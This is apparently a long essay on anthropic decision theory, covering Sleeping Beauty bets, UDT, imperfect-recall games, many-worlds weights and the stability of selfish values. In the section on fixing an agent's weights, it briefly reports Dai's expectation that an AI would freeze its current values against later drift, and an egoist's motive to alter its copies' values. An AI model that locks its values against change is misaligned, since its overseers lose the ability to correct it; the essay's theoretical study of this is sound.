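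A side bet helps a little in telling whether the weight is a value or a probability. Suppose the agent has a sister who exists however the coin lands. The agent pays up to 1/2 for a ticket for her sister and up to 2/3 for each of her copies' tickets. The natural explanation is that she thinks the coin is fair and adds up her copies' gains. But both prices also fit if she gives tails a probability of 2/3, averages over her copies, and cares half as much about her sister on tails as on heads. Caring about her sister in this way would be odd, but no bet rules it out.

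Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* describes a natural way to try to settle the dispute between halfers and thirders, which is to turn Sleeping Beauty into a decision problem, work out how she would act on each belief, and ask whether that is reasonable. This can expose a bad combination of beliefs, values and decision theory, but it cannot test the belief separately from the other two.

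### Probability as a degree of caring

If bets cannot separate the two factors, perhaps there is only one. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai considers four accounts of what the probability of a possible world might be:

| Which worlds are real | What a world's probability measures | Dai's difficulty with it |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | Belief that this is the real one | It seems arbitrary which world gets to be real |
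| All of them | Belief that I am in this one | Nothing favours any world in advance, but they cannot all have equal weight |
| All, to different degrees | How real the world is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real |
| All of them | How much I care about the world | It seems arbitrary which worlds I care about |

Dai leans towards the last account because it best accommodates arbitrary numbers. An agent's starting probabilities should represent total ignorance, yet any particular set contains some information. The Solomonoff measure, for example, depends on which computer runs the programs. This arbitrariness matters less if the numbers measure caring, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. The account also suits UDT, which never updates a world's probability and uses it only to multiply a utility.

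One commenter asked why, in that case, anyone should care about worlds where things go badly, when they could choose a "wishful thinking" prior that gives all the weight to worlds where everything works out. Dai replied that people don't do this for the same reason they don't change their utility functions to give everything infinite utility. They already care about other worlds and want to improve them. Dai also asked whether someone who became convinced that all possible worlds are real would put all their money into lottery tickets. If not, they presumably already care more about simple, orderly worlds.

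Dai worried that this account adds one more hard problem to "values", "where it may never be solved". He was writing about starting probabilities in general, but the worry applies equally to anthropic puzzles. A halfer and a thirder who both accept the account disagree about how much two people matter compared with one, and no longer about the coin. Their dispute is a choice between averaging and adding, each of which has serious problems as an ethical view. The account explains why no further fact about the coin would settle the dispute, but it does not determine what either of them should pay for a bet on the coin.

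### Counting the second ticket twice

Since the two factors multiply, an agent can easily include the same consideration in both. Suppose a person wakes in the incubator, updates to a probability of 2/3 for tails because tails has twice as many people, and also counts the ticket that their copy will buy. The second person on tails then counts twice, once in the probability and once in the number of tickets. Like the gnomes with total concern, this person pays up to 4/5 for a ticket, although the best policy for someone who adds up everyone's gains is to pay no more than 2/3.

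| | Counts one ticket | Counts both tickets on tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives tails 1/2** | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **Gives tails 2/3** | 2/3 | 4/5 |

Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes a Dutch book, due to the philosopher Rachael Briggs, against agents in the bottom right corner. On Sunday, Sleeping Beauty accepts a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can take a bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. If she assigns tails a probability of 2/3 and counts both wakings, the second bet has an expected value of 2/3 × $10 − 1/3 × $20, which is zero, so she will take it for a tiny bonus. She then loses $5 however the coin lands. A thirder who counts only the present waking refuses the second bet, and so does a halfer who counts both.

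Double counting can occur outside anthropic puzzles. In an example from Paul Christiano, an agent thinks a mathematical statement is as likely to be true as false, and checks it on a calculator that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. If the calculator shows "true", the agent should bet at odds of 99 to 1. Now suppose many copies of the agent, each with a calculator, face the same choice. If the statement is true, 99% of them see "true" and bet, compared with 1% if it is false. An agent that has already updated to 99 to 1, and then counts 99 times as many bets if the statement is true, will accept odds of 9,801 to 1. An agent that evaluates the policy ex ante counts the factor of 99 only once, through the number of copies who bet.

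An agent makes the mistake only if it updates, counts linked decisions and cares about the other bettors, so giving up any one of these avoids it. DiGiovanni, who defends updating even where it leads to ex ante losses, objects to treating the problem as evidence about what to believe. If it were, people would have to change their probability of tails whenever they became more altruistic or changed their minds about decision theory. UDT does not have this problem because it never updates, so the number of copies affects only the utilities.

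### When one player forgets or has copies

Game theorists have worked out more exactly which beliefs go with which decision theory. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, study games with a single player who forgets earlier moves, or who acts through several copies that cannot share what they know. Policies can include random choices. An information set is a group of decision points that the player cannot tell apart. The incubator's three decision points, one room on heads and two on tails, form its only information set.

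The paper considers two ways for a player at an information set *I* to form beliefs. Generalised thirding gives decision point *h* the probability

P(*h*) / Fr(*I*),

where P(*h*) is the chance that play reaches *h* and Fr(*I*) is the expected number of visits to *I*. In the incubator, each of the three points has a ½ chance and the expected number of visits is 1½, so each has a probability of 1/3. Generalised double halving instead gives probabilities to complete courses of play. If a course *z* passes through *I*, its probability is

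P(*z*) / P(*I*),

where P(*I*) is the chance of visiting *I* at least once. Somebody wakes in the incubator however the coin lands, so P(*I*) is 1 and tails keeps its probability of ½.

Tewolde and colleagues pair generalised thirding with causal decision theory, under which the player can change the act at the present decision point but takes the acts at all other points as fixed. They pair generalised double halving with evidential decision theory, under which a change applies at every point in the information set. These pairings correspond to the two ways of reaching 2/3 in the table above. Under either pairing, a policy is an equilibrium if the player, on reaching any information set, expects no gain from departing from the policy.

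The ex ante best policy is always an equilibrium under both pairings, a result the paper credits to earlier work by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. An agent using either pairing therefore has no reason to abandon this policy once it is following it, but it may also have no reason to abandon a much worse one. Suppose two copies in identical rooms must each press a green or a red button. They share a prize of 10 if both press green and 1 if both press red, and get nothing otherwise.

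| Policy | Expected prize | Equilibrium with evidential theory and double halving? | Equilibrium with causal theory and thirding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always green** | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| **Always red** | 1 | No | Yes |
| **Green with probability 1/11** | 10/11 | No | Yes |

A causal decision theorist who expects the other copy to press red also presses red. If both copies press green with probability 1/11, either button is worth 10/11, so neither copy has a reason to change, even though this policy is the worst available. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the causal equilibria are exactly the policies that satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, a standard test for a maximum. The test checks only the immediate effect of small changes, so some policies that are not maxima also pass it.

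The evidential pairing avoids both bad policies because a change affects both copies at once. But if the rooms are numbered, each copy has its own information set, and "always red" becomes an equilibrium under this pairing too, because neither copy can gain by changing its own answer alone. Dai's revised version of UDT avoids this by choosing all the answers together.

Choosing them together is computationally harder. Finding the ex ante best policy is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Even approximating the best policy is hard on standard assumptions. Finding an equilibrium appears to be easier. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding a causal equilibrium to high precision is as hard as any problem in CLS, a class of problems about local improvement in continuous quantities. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde,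 Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for evidential equilibria and PLS, a class of local search problems with discrete steps, if the number of actions at each information set is fixed. Under the same condition, fast methods can find rough versions of both kinds of equilibrium.

All these results for a single player assume that the copies share one payoff. If each copy has its own, there is no single quantity for a policy to maximise, and the two pairings can disagree. A selfish buyer in the incubator pays up to 2/3 with thirding and causal decision theory, but only up to 1/2 with double halving and evidential decision theory. These are the prices for physical and psychological selfishness, respectively. The mathematics that made the pairings agree does not help to choose between them here, because it relied on each copy counting the other's gain as its own.

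A policy that is best for everyone can also stop being an equilibrium if the copies are selfish. When the numbered copies could each give up a bar of chocolate so that the other received three, selfish copies both kept their bars. If each copy's payoff were the total number of bars, giving would be an equilibrium, because a copy that kept its bar would reduce the total from six to four.

When a forgetful player faces an opponent with directly opposed interests, there may be no Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by switching. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a forgetful penalty taker who must choose left or right twice, and shoots successfully only if the choices match. The goalkeeper can exploit any predictable choice, but if the penalty taker picks at random each time, the two choices often fail to match. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018),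 in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, prove that weaker equilibria, which treat a forgetful player as several selves, always exist. But these selves can still do badly together when none of them has a reason to change, as in the example of the red and green buttons.

### The caring measure in many-worlds theory

Physicists and philosophers have had a similar argument about quantum mechanics. In Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. Each branch has a weight, the squared size of a number called its amplitude. The Born rule treats these weights as probabilities, and it agrees extremely well with experiment. But if all the results occur, it is unclear what the probabilities are probabilities of.

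Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, answers that the weights measure how much a rational person cares about each of their future branches. Someone about to measure a particle's spin has nothing to be uncertain about, because they know that one successor will see "up" and another will see "down", but they still have to weigh the successors' interests against each other. In Greaves's example, if the person signs a form, the "up" successor must eat olives, which they hate, and the "down" successor gets chocolate. If the person doesn't sign, neither successor gets anything. Suppose the olives are worth −1 and the chocolate 1. If the "down" branch has a weight of 0.7 and the "up" branch 0.3, signing is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the person should sign. Someone who was unsure which result would occur, and gave "down" a probability of 0.7, would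 also sign.

Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, keep the usual sense of "probability". They point out that just after the universe branches, an observer who has not seen the result does not know which branch they are in. The observer should use the weights to decide how confident to be of being in each branch.

Greaves and Wallace object to caring equally about every branch, though it may seem fairer, because branches have no definite number. Physics does not determine exactly where one ends and another begins. Wallace adds that the rule would give odd advice even if branches had a definite number. Suppose a measurement creates two branches, one of which contains a reward worth *r*. If each branch counts equally, the measurement is worth *r*/2. If the person with the reward then makes another two-way measurement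 that does not matter to anyone, there are three branches, two with rewards, and the value rises to 2*r*/3. Khawaja has since defended a form of branch counting in *Conquering Mount Everett*, including against the objection that the number of branches is vague.

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, accepts that caring is a better starting point than uncertainty, but denies that rationality requires people to care in proportion to the weights. He imagines losing a leg to a shark. Surgeons offer to replace it by copying his whole body and taking a leg from the copy, who will wake up without it. Price would be unhappy about this, and learning that the copy was in a branch with very little weight would not reassure him. We normally ignore unlikely victims because they probably will not exist. In many-worlds theory, the victim certainly exists, so Price asks why a low weight should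 make the victim's suffering matter less.

Price also thinks people may care about fairness between their successors. He compares leaving $1,000 to each of seven children with leaving $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. No child is worse off under the second will, but many people would consider it worse because it is unjust.

Wallace replies that a person can express such concerns by changing their utility function. If they count bad outcomes for more and good outcomes for less, they will reject most bargains that harm one successor to benefit others. But if they refuse any risk of a terrible outcome, however tiny the weight of its branch, they violate continuity, which requires that a small enough change in the weights not reverse a strict preference. Wallace considers this requirement unavoidable because nobody can control or distinguish physical acts perfectly.

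Changing how much each outcome counts answers part of Price's objection, but not the example of the children. Anyone who assigns more utility to a child receiving more money prefers the second will. To prefer the first, they must include what the other children received in the description of a child's outcome. Wallace allows similar redescriptions elsewhere, such as treating "history after a coin toss" as a different outcome from "history". But as he warns, the more freely people redescribe outcomes, the less we can infer about the weights from their choices.

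Wallace's main argument for the weights is that other rules set people against their own successors. Finkelstein (2009), in *Has the Born rule been proven?*, replies that people who follow the Born rule also differ from their successors, because before a measurement they care about the weights of the coming branches, whereas their successors do not care about the weights of their own branches and generally do not know them. Finkelstein concludes that some disagreement with one's successors must be rational, which weakens the case for the Born rule as a requirement of rationality. Greaves had already accepted less than a proof, holding that caring in proportion to the weights may simply be part of being rational in a branching universe.

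Copies in the incubator have no physical weights of this kind, but their number is definite, so the objection that branches cannot be counted does not apply to them. The analogy therefore supports treating a measure over successors as a degree of caring, but it does not determine what measure an agent should use for copies.

### Whether experience could teach the probabilities

People learn how biased a coin is by tossing it many times. If anthropic probabilities are more than degrees of caring, people might be able to learn them the same way. Suppose a machine starts with one person and tosses a coin 20 times. Whenever the coin lands tails, the machine copies everyone, and all the copies keep their memories. At the end, each person looks back at how often the coin landed tails.

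The chance of 13 or more tails is only 13%, but those sequences produce so many copies that they contain 66% of the expected number of people. A thirder, who gives each possible person equal weight, therefore expects about 13 tails, while a halfer expects about 10. Over a much longer series, the records would support the halfer in almost every possible run, but they would support the thirder for almost everyone across all possible runs. Which view the records support depends on whether we count runs or people, as it does with repeated runs of the incubator.

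The result is clearer if each person has a separate coin. Of 1,000 people who start, about 500 get heads and are not copied, and about 500 get tails and are each duplicated, making 1,000. Two thirds of the people now remember tails, and after further rounds, about two thirds of the tosses people remember are still tails on average. Nearly everyone would learn to expect tails two thirds of the time. But halfers can agree with this, because people who got heads and people who got tails live in the same world. Adding enough bystanders to the incubator moved the halfer's price towards 2/3 for a similar reason. This reasoning does not extend to a single coin that determines how many people exist.

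Many-worlds theory faces the same difficulty with evidence. Greaves notes that it predicts a branch for every possible series of results, so no series can count against it unless observers have some basis for expecting certain branches rather than others. Wallace accepts that some successors will see misleading results and draw the wrong conclusions. He compares them to people in a country whose government truthfully announces that it watches one person in ten million. The five or six people who discover they are being watched will reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the government is lying. Wallace sees no contradiction in this as long as people follow a rule of not caring about the unlucky cases. But if so, people must have a measure before they can use the frequencies as evidence for it.

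The discussion of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* reached a similar point. The commenter who had asked about wishful thinking recalled trying it when younger, and took its failure as evidence of living in a simple world that ignores wishes. Dai had suggested that this might just be how caring more about simple worlds feels from the inside. The past failures rule out worlds where those wishes came true, but they do not determine how to weigh the remaining worlds, including those where wishes start to work tomorrow.

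A person could still learn what to pay for tickets by trial and error. If they watch many runs of the incubator and add up the profit on every ticket, they will find that buying makes money at any price below 2/3. If they instead record the average profit per buyer in each run, they will find that it makes money only below 1/2. Both calculations are correct and use the same coin tosses, so the choice between them depends on whether a second winner makes the result twice as good.

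## What happens when a copy learns which one it is

Selfish copies in the incubator can agree on a price because none knows which room it is in. Once each copy learns its room or name, "me" refers to a different person for each of them, and they may no longer want to follow the policy they would all have chosen before. An agent that foresees this has a reason to change its values beforehand.

### Three ways to build a selfish agent

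*Where do selfish values come from?* compares three designs for a selfish agent. A perception-based agent gets its utility from what it perceives. Dai's example is AIXI, an idealized agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations and chooses the actions it expects to bring the best future observations. Its utility function does not need the word "me", because it receives only its own perceptions.

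A fixed-description agent's utility function over worlds contains a description of the agent and never changes. A narrowing agent's utility function over worlds changes with experience. The agent starts out caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. Fewer and fewer people share all its observations, until it cares only about itself.

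| Design | What utility depends on | Effect of learning "I am copy 1" |
|---|---|---|
| **Perception-based** | The agent's own perceptions | The agent expects only copy 1's perceptions, so it favours copy 1 |
| **Fixed-description** | The world, with constant weights | The weights stay the same |
| **Narrowing** | The world, with weights that can drop to 0 | The agent stops caring about copy 2 |

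One commenter used a duck pond near their childhood home to illustrate the difference between caring about perceptions and caring about the world. Someone who cares how many ducks are in the pond wants there to be ducks, even if they never see them. If they cared only about how many ducks they believed were there, they could take a drug that made them believe there were more.

Dai thinks that perception-based and narrowing agents would choose to change themselves. Fixed-description agents would not, but Dai doubts that people are born with the necessary description. People might therefore have one of the two unstable designs, or might have started with one and later turned themselves into fixed-description agents. Another commenter did not find selfishness mysterious, since people are connected only to their own nervous systems and feel only their own pains. Dai replied that this describes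 a perception-based agent, so it has the same problems.

A narrowing agent never changes the probability of a world. But if it sees a coin land heads, it stops caring about everyone who saw tails, which affects its choices just as setting the probability of tails to zero would. This can go badly when the agent's policy affects what it observes. In an example from Benja Fallenstein, adapted here to smaller stakes, a reliable predictor wakes someone from suspended animation in 2100. Humanity has either flourished or died out, with equal probability. The predictor hands over a button only if humanity flourished and it predicts the sleeper will press, or if humanity died out and it predicts the sleeper will not. Pressing costs the sleeper 1 unit of welfare and does nothing else.

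Suppose the sleeper's life is worth 10 in a flourishing world and 2 in an empty one. A policy of pressing gives 9 or 2, an average of 5½, while not pressing gives 10 or 2, an average of 6. But a narrowing agent that has received the button counts only people who received it. If its policy is to press, that person lives in the flourishing world and has a life worth 9. If its policy is not to press, that person lives in the empty world and has a life worth 2. The agent therefore presses, although pressing does nothing for humanity and can only make its own life worse.

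### An egoist about to be copied

In Dai's simplest case of instability, a perception-based egoist is about to be copied, which will leave two copies in the same world. One of them will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other.

| | Value of taking 1 | Value of giving 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Original, equally likely to become either copy** | ½ × 1 = ½ | ½ × 2 = 1 |
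| **Copy that has the choice** | 1 | 0 |

The original prefers that whichever copy faces the choice should give. That copy has the same kind of utility function as the original, but it knows it will not feel the other copy's pleasure, so it takes the 1 unit. The original would gain half a unit on average if its copies were willing to give, so it would give up anything less than that to change their values. Linked decisions do not help, because only one copy has a decision to make.

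This conflict does not violate the principle of consistency in Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), because the principle applies only to copies with the same preferences. The original and its successor would both ask for "pleasure for me", but they want different outcomes.

The result depends on which copy the original expects to become. If it has a probability *q* of becoming the copy with the choice, taking is worth *q* and giving is worth 2(1 − *q*), so it prefers giving only when *q* is below 2/3. Suppose the original is an egoist that identifies with its current body and regards the duplicate as someone else. If the original body will have the choice, *q* is 1, and the egoist wants its successor to take the 1 unit. If the duplicate will have the choice, *q* is 0, and the egoist wants the duplicate to give. But the duplicate identifies with its own body in the same way, so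 it takes. The egoist therefore also has a reason to change the duplicate's values, but it would rather make the duplicate serve it than make the duplicate care about them both.

### Paying for a prize in another world

In counterfactual mugging, one copy hands Omega $100 and a copy in a different possible world receives $10,000. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) puts the average gain from a policy of paying at $4,950. Someone who knew about the deal in advance could sign a contract to lose $1,000 if they refused to pay. But Omega explains the deal only after the coin has landed, when the copy asked for $100 can no longer gain any money by paying.

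According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theorists refuse, while UDT agents pay. Perception-based agents also refuse. To show why, a commenter on Dai's essay replaced AIXI with a simpler agent that considers just two environments, one for each side of the coin. Once this agent learns how the coin landed, it gives the other environment a probability of 0, so paying would only lose it $100. Another commenter doubted that the full AIXI has a definite answer, because AIXI reasons about programs that generate observations and it is unclear how anyone could explain Omega's offer to it in those terms. A narrowing agent refuses because it no longer cares about anyone who saw the coin land the other way. But before the toss, both the simplified AIXI and the narrowing agent would sign the contract.

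Paying is less attractive if other predictors might reward people for refusing. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, paying is worth $4,950(1 − *p*) and refusing is worth $10,000*p*. Paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. A UDT agent that starts with *p* = ½ will therefore refuse even when it meets Omega, because it does not update on the meeting.

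Dai has considered a compromise in which an agent gives the other world less weight, but not zero. If the agent multiplies utility in that world by a factor *k* and the prize there is *G* dollars, it pays when *kG* is more than 100. For the usual prize of $10,000, *k* only has to be above 0.01, but for a prize of $101 it has to be above 100/101, or about 0.99.

| Weight on the other world (*k*) | The agent pays $100 if the prize is above |
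|---|---|
| 1 | $100 |
| 0.99 | about $101 |
| 0.5 | $200 |
| 0.01 | $10,000 |
| 0 | It never pays |

An agent whose *k* is ½ pays in the standard problem, but its values are still unstable. If the prize is $150, then before the toss, when both worlds count equally, it would sign a contract to pay, but it would regret signing if it then had to pay. Raising *k* shrinks the range of prizes that cause this conflict, but the conflict disappears only when *k* reaches 1.

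Dai also suggested splitting an agent's utility function into a concern for others that never changes and a concern for the agent itself that changes with its observations. Such an agent might pay if Omega's prize went to a hospital but refuse if the prize went to its own counterpart.

Even an agent that sets *k* to 0 can pay in a symmetrical version of the problem. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would also have paed had the coin landed the other way. An agent that would pay in both cases ends up $9,900 ahead either way. It therefore has reason to pay even if it cares only about the world it is in, as long as it recognises that its decisions in the two cases are linked.

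The earlier self of someone who refuses Omega would have wanted to change that person's values, but this does not show that refusing is a mistake. In a discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Dai argued that agents who expect such conflicts with their later selves should stop updating and give up their indexical values. Most agents in the universe would then descend from agents that had made this change, and Dai found it odd that updating could be correct if almost nobody did it. DiGiovanni replied that those agents do not update because their predecessors bound them, whereas no predecessor had bound him.

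DiGiovanni also quotes Brian Hedden, a philosopher who applies standards of rationality to a person at a single time. Separate people can predictably produce a result that is bad for all of them without anyone being irrational, and Hedden thinks the same is true of one person's successive selves. This is a reasonable defence of someone who already knows how the coin landed, but it gives no reason to keep one's values unchanged before the toss or the copying, when changing them would still be beneficial.

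### The news that she is in Room 1

Dai found a similar conflict in the incubator. Armstrong had argued that selfish buyers should act like agents with average concern, and so pay up to 1/2 for a ticket on tails. Suppose that heads creates one person, in Room 1, and tails creates two, one in Room 1 and one in Room 2. Dai asked what price £*x* a selfish Sleeping Beauty should pay for a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed heads, after she is told that she is in Room 1.

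Armstrong answered with two prices. Before hearing the news, she can consider what to do if she gets this offer. On heads, accepting gains her 1 − *x*. On tails, there is an even chance that she is in Room 2 and never gets the offer, so her expected loss is only *x*/2. A policy of accepting is worth

½ × (1 − *x*) − ½ × *x*/2 = ½ − ¾*x*,

which is positive below 2/3. After the news, she knows that on tails she would lose the whole of *x*. Accepting is then worth ½ × (1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* = ½ − *x*, and she pays no more than 1/2.

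Armstrong explains this by saying that the news changes her utility as well as her information. Her utility on tails used to be the average for the two rooms, and now it is the utility of the person in Room 1. She can still pay up to 2/3 if she keeps to the policy she would have chosen earlier, but if she abandons it, a trader may be able to exploit her.

For example, before she learns which room she is in, a trader could charge her 2p for a contract to buy the heads ticket at 60p if she is in Room 1. The contract is worth ½ − ¾ × 0.60, or 5p, to her, so she signs. If she then learns that she is in Room 1, the ticket is worth only 50p to her, so she sells it back for 55p and is 7p poorer, counting the fee. If she is in Room 2, she has lost the 2p fee, so she loses money in either room, however the coin landed.

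Other agents do not have this problem. The price of the heads ticket depends on how much weight the person in Room 1 has in each world:

| Kind of concern | Weight of Room 1 on heads | Weight of Room 1 on tails | Price before the news | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total** | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Average** | 1 | ½ | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| **Selfish, in Armstrong's reply** | 1 | ½ before the news, 1 after | 2/3 | 1/2 |

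The selfish price changes because the news doubles the weight of the person in Room 1 on tails. But a physically selfish agent, who gives no value to worlds where she does not exist, pays up to 1/2 both before and after the news. From the start, she has a 1/4 chance of being the person in Room 1 on heads and a 1/4 chance of being the person there on tails, so she weights the two cases equally.

Changing the weights in this way can also make evidence useless. In another of Dai's examples, an experimenter tosses a fair coin, tells 99 people how it landed, and tells one other person the opposite. Someone who hears "heads" should surely pay up to 99p for a ticket that pays £1 on heads. Armstrong pointed out that an agent with average concern for all 100 people pays that much, since at a price of £*x*, 99 people gain £(1 − *x*) on heads and only one person loses £*x* on tails.

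Dai objected that a selfish agent should average only over people who might be "me", here those who heard "heads". Their average gain on heads is 1 − *x* and their average loss on tails is *x*, so the price falls to 50p. Dai added that in an infinite universe, somebody makes every possible observation whichever theory is true, so an agent that averaged this way would never change its odds in response to evidence. Armstrong replied that the agent would also have to consider that people are much more likely to hear "heads" if the coin landed heads.

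A narrowing agent gets this case right. When it hears "heads", it sets the weight of everyone who heard "tails" to 0 and leaves the other weights unchanged. That leaves 99 people who count if the coin landed heads and one who counts if it landed tails, so the agent pays up to 99p. The error comes from raising the remaining weights to make up for those set to 0.

### Regret under either name

The commenter lackofcheese made a related complaint about selfish agents who bet at halfer odds. In the version with Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, a halfer who does not know her name pays up to 1/2 for a ticket on tails. Suppose she then learns that she is Sleeping Beauty, and stops caring about the world that contains only Snow White. The heads world that still matters to her has a probability of ¼, and tails has a probability of ½, so buying is worth

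½ × (1 − *x*) − ¼ × *x* = ½ − ¾*x*,

and she would pay up to 2/3. The calculation is the same if she learns that she is Snow White. If tickets cost 55p, she refuses to buy one, even though she knows that she would want it whichever name she learned.

Armstrong replied that the paradox disappears if the agent takes linked decisions into account, and that a thirder who ignored them would face a similar paradox. Suppose that on tails each ticket pays its £1 to the other copy. If both copies buy, each still gains 1 − *x*, so a physically selfish agent should pay up to 2/3. But if she learns her name and then treats the other copy's choice as fixed, her own ticket brings her nothing, so she refuses to buy.

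lackofcheese agreed that linked decisions would lead the thirder to buy this ticket both before and after learning her name, but denied that they help the halfer. An agent that pays Omega gives up money so that its counterpart can gain more. The halfer's refusal does not help anyone in this way, because Sleeping Beauty and Snow White would both prefer a policy of buying at 55p once they knew their names. lackofcheese is right that linkage is not enough. Sleeping Beauty's decision is linked to the one Snow White makes when she is alone on heads, but this gives Sleeping Beauty a reason to refuse only if she still cares about the money Snow White would lose.

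Armstrong later attributed the problem to combining two rules. The halfer averages over the people she might be and ignores worlds in which she turns out not to exist. lackofcheese accepted that the complaint applies to this combination and not to every halfer. As in the Room 1 case, the price changes because a weight changes. Sleeping Beauty's weight on tails is ½ while she might be either person and rises to 1 when she learns her name. If it stayed at ½, buying would be worth ½ × ½ × (1 − *x*) − ¼ × *x* = ¼ − ½*x*, and her price would still be 1/2.

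The psychologically selfish agent that Armstrong defined in 2017 avoids the regret differently. After learning her name, she still values whoever exists on heads, so her price also stays at 1/2. But this means a Sleeping Beauty who knows who she is must care about money that only Snow White could lose.

### Selfish values that last

Armstrong has described which selfish agents would want to keep their values. A causal decision theorist would not if it values all its own future selves but no other copies. If a machine is about to duplicate this agent, it values both of its successors and wants them to cooperate. But each successor inherits the same utility function, so it values only its own future and not the other's. If each can take 1 unit or give the other 2, both take, and they end up with 1 each when they could have had 2. To get what it wants, the original needs successors whose selfish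 preferences differ from its own.

Armstrong suggests that the agent could avoid this by adopting UDT, by committing itself before the duplication, or by valuing all its copies equally. The last option works even for causal decision theorists, because each then prefers giving 2 units to taking 1.

Armstrong also counts a selfish agent as stable if it discounts its future exponentially, so that each further day of delay reduces a future self's weight by the same proportion. If the weight falls by 10% a day, the agent's self in eleven days has 90% of the weight of its self in ten days, and the ratio is still 90% ten days later. With any other pattern of discounting, the ratio can change as the dates approach, which can cause reversals like the one in Ahmed's chocolate example. But exponential discounting only settles conflicts between earlier and later selves. Two duplicates who discount this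 way but don't care about each other will still both take the 1 unit.

Armstrong concludes that selfishness "is not a stable concept", because agents who can change their definition of it will have a motive to do so. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies this kind of stability more formally. It examines when an agent's properties "tile", meaning that the agent maintains them over time. Earlier work on tiling concerned agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion. Löb's theorem was an obstacle to that work because it limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. *Understanding Trust* instead sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT.

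An agent can also be stable because it is more selfish than an ordinary egoist. Armstrong imagines one that regards itself as a different person at each moment and gives no weight to its future selves. It would soon die, because it would have no reason to eat or avoid cliffs. But it would never want to change its successors' values, since it does not care what happens to them.

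## At what point in an agent's life the weights should be fixed

An agent that wants stable values still has to decide which values to make permanent. If its concern for others has changed during its life, it could fix its current weights, return to earlier ones, or let the weights keep changing. Dai sets out these options in *Where do selfish values come from?*, mainly for the narrowing agent, which starts out caring about everyone and stops caring about people who have not shared its observations.

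### Freezing, rewinding or keeping selfish values

Suppose that a machine duplicates a narrowing agent, and one of the copies learns that it is copy 1. Before the news it gave both copies a weight of 1, and now it gives copy 2 a weight of 0. The options lead to different weights if the machine later duplicates copy 1 into 1a and 1b:

| Option | Copy 1's weights now | Weights after the second duplication |
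|---|---|---|
| **Freeze** | 1 for itself, 0 for copy 2 | 1 each for 1a and 1b, 0 for copy 2 |
| **Rewind** | 1 for each copy | 1 each for 1a, 1b and copy 2 |
| **Keep the unstable values** | 1 for itself, 0 for copy 2 | Once 1a and 1b know their names, each gives itself 1 and everyone else 0 |

The agent freezes its values by replacing "me" with a fixed description of whoever it cares about now. Dai expects an AI with narrowing values to do this because it would use its decision procedure to judge that same procedure. A successor that shares the AI's current values, whatever they are, will promote them better than one whose values have drifted.

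Freezing an agent's values prevents conflicts with its later selves, but if the agent does this after learning which copy it is, its conflict with the other copy becomes permanent. Each copy would still take 1 unit of welfare for itself rather than give the other 2 units. If the agent had frozen its values before learning which copy it was, both copies would give.

Fixing the weights also lets an agent's self at one moment decide for all its later selves. A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* objected that a future self will know more, and asked whether we would want our ten-year-old selves to have had that power. An agent with fixed weights can still learn facts, and its policy can respond to them, but it cannot change its mind about whom to care about.

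A person does not have to judge by their present values. Dai observes that people judge themselves by something we call "normativity" or "philosophy", which nobody has reduced to a procedure. They might conclude that they were wrong to let observations change their values, and try to undo the change. Copy 1 would then give copy 2 its old weight back. But if this change was a mistake, the earlier ones probably were too. An agent that undoes them all is no longer selfish, because it returns to the values it had before its first observation, when it cared about everyone. It could stop partway, but it would need a reason to treat some changes as mistakes and others as sound.

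Rewinding is a sacrifice by copy 1's present values, unless copy 2's decision is linked to copy 1's and both start giving. Rewinding also assumes that the agent once had impartial values to return to. Dai stipulated that it did to make the example concrete, but a human infant may never have cared about everyone.

As a reason to keep unstable values, Dai suggests that people might value having a decision theory that is not too alien. They would then be accepting any losses in exchange for something they want. The egoist who was about to be copied would have given up anything less than half a unit of pleasure to change its copies' values, so it should leave those values unchanged if it values its familiar way of deciding at more than half a unit. If the stakes were a million times larger, it would have to value that familiarity at more than half a million units.

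Dai does not choose between the options. In a later discussion of the same problem, another participant recommended deciding in advance to keep caring about all one's copies, but saw no particular need to reverse changes that had already happened. If someone's preferences are about to turn into either A or B at random, it is worth giving something up to have them turn into a suitable mixture of the two instead. A person who might become either of two copies already has that mixture, because they care about both. This is a good argument for fixing the weights early, but it does not help someone who already knows which copy they are.

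Fixing the weights is not enough if the agent still updates its probabilities. A commenter on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* suggested that even non-indexical values are not reflectively consistent in an agent that updates. For example, someone who wants money only for a hospital would agree in advance to pay in counterfactual mugging. If they then learn that the coin landed heads and set the probability of tails to zero, they will want to keep the $100 for the hospital. A stable agent therefore has to fix its prior (its starting probabilities for worlds) as well as its weights.

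### The Bomb problem

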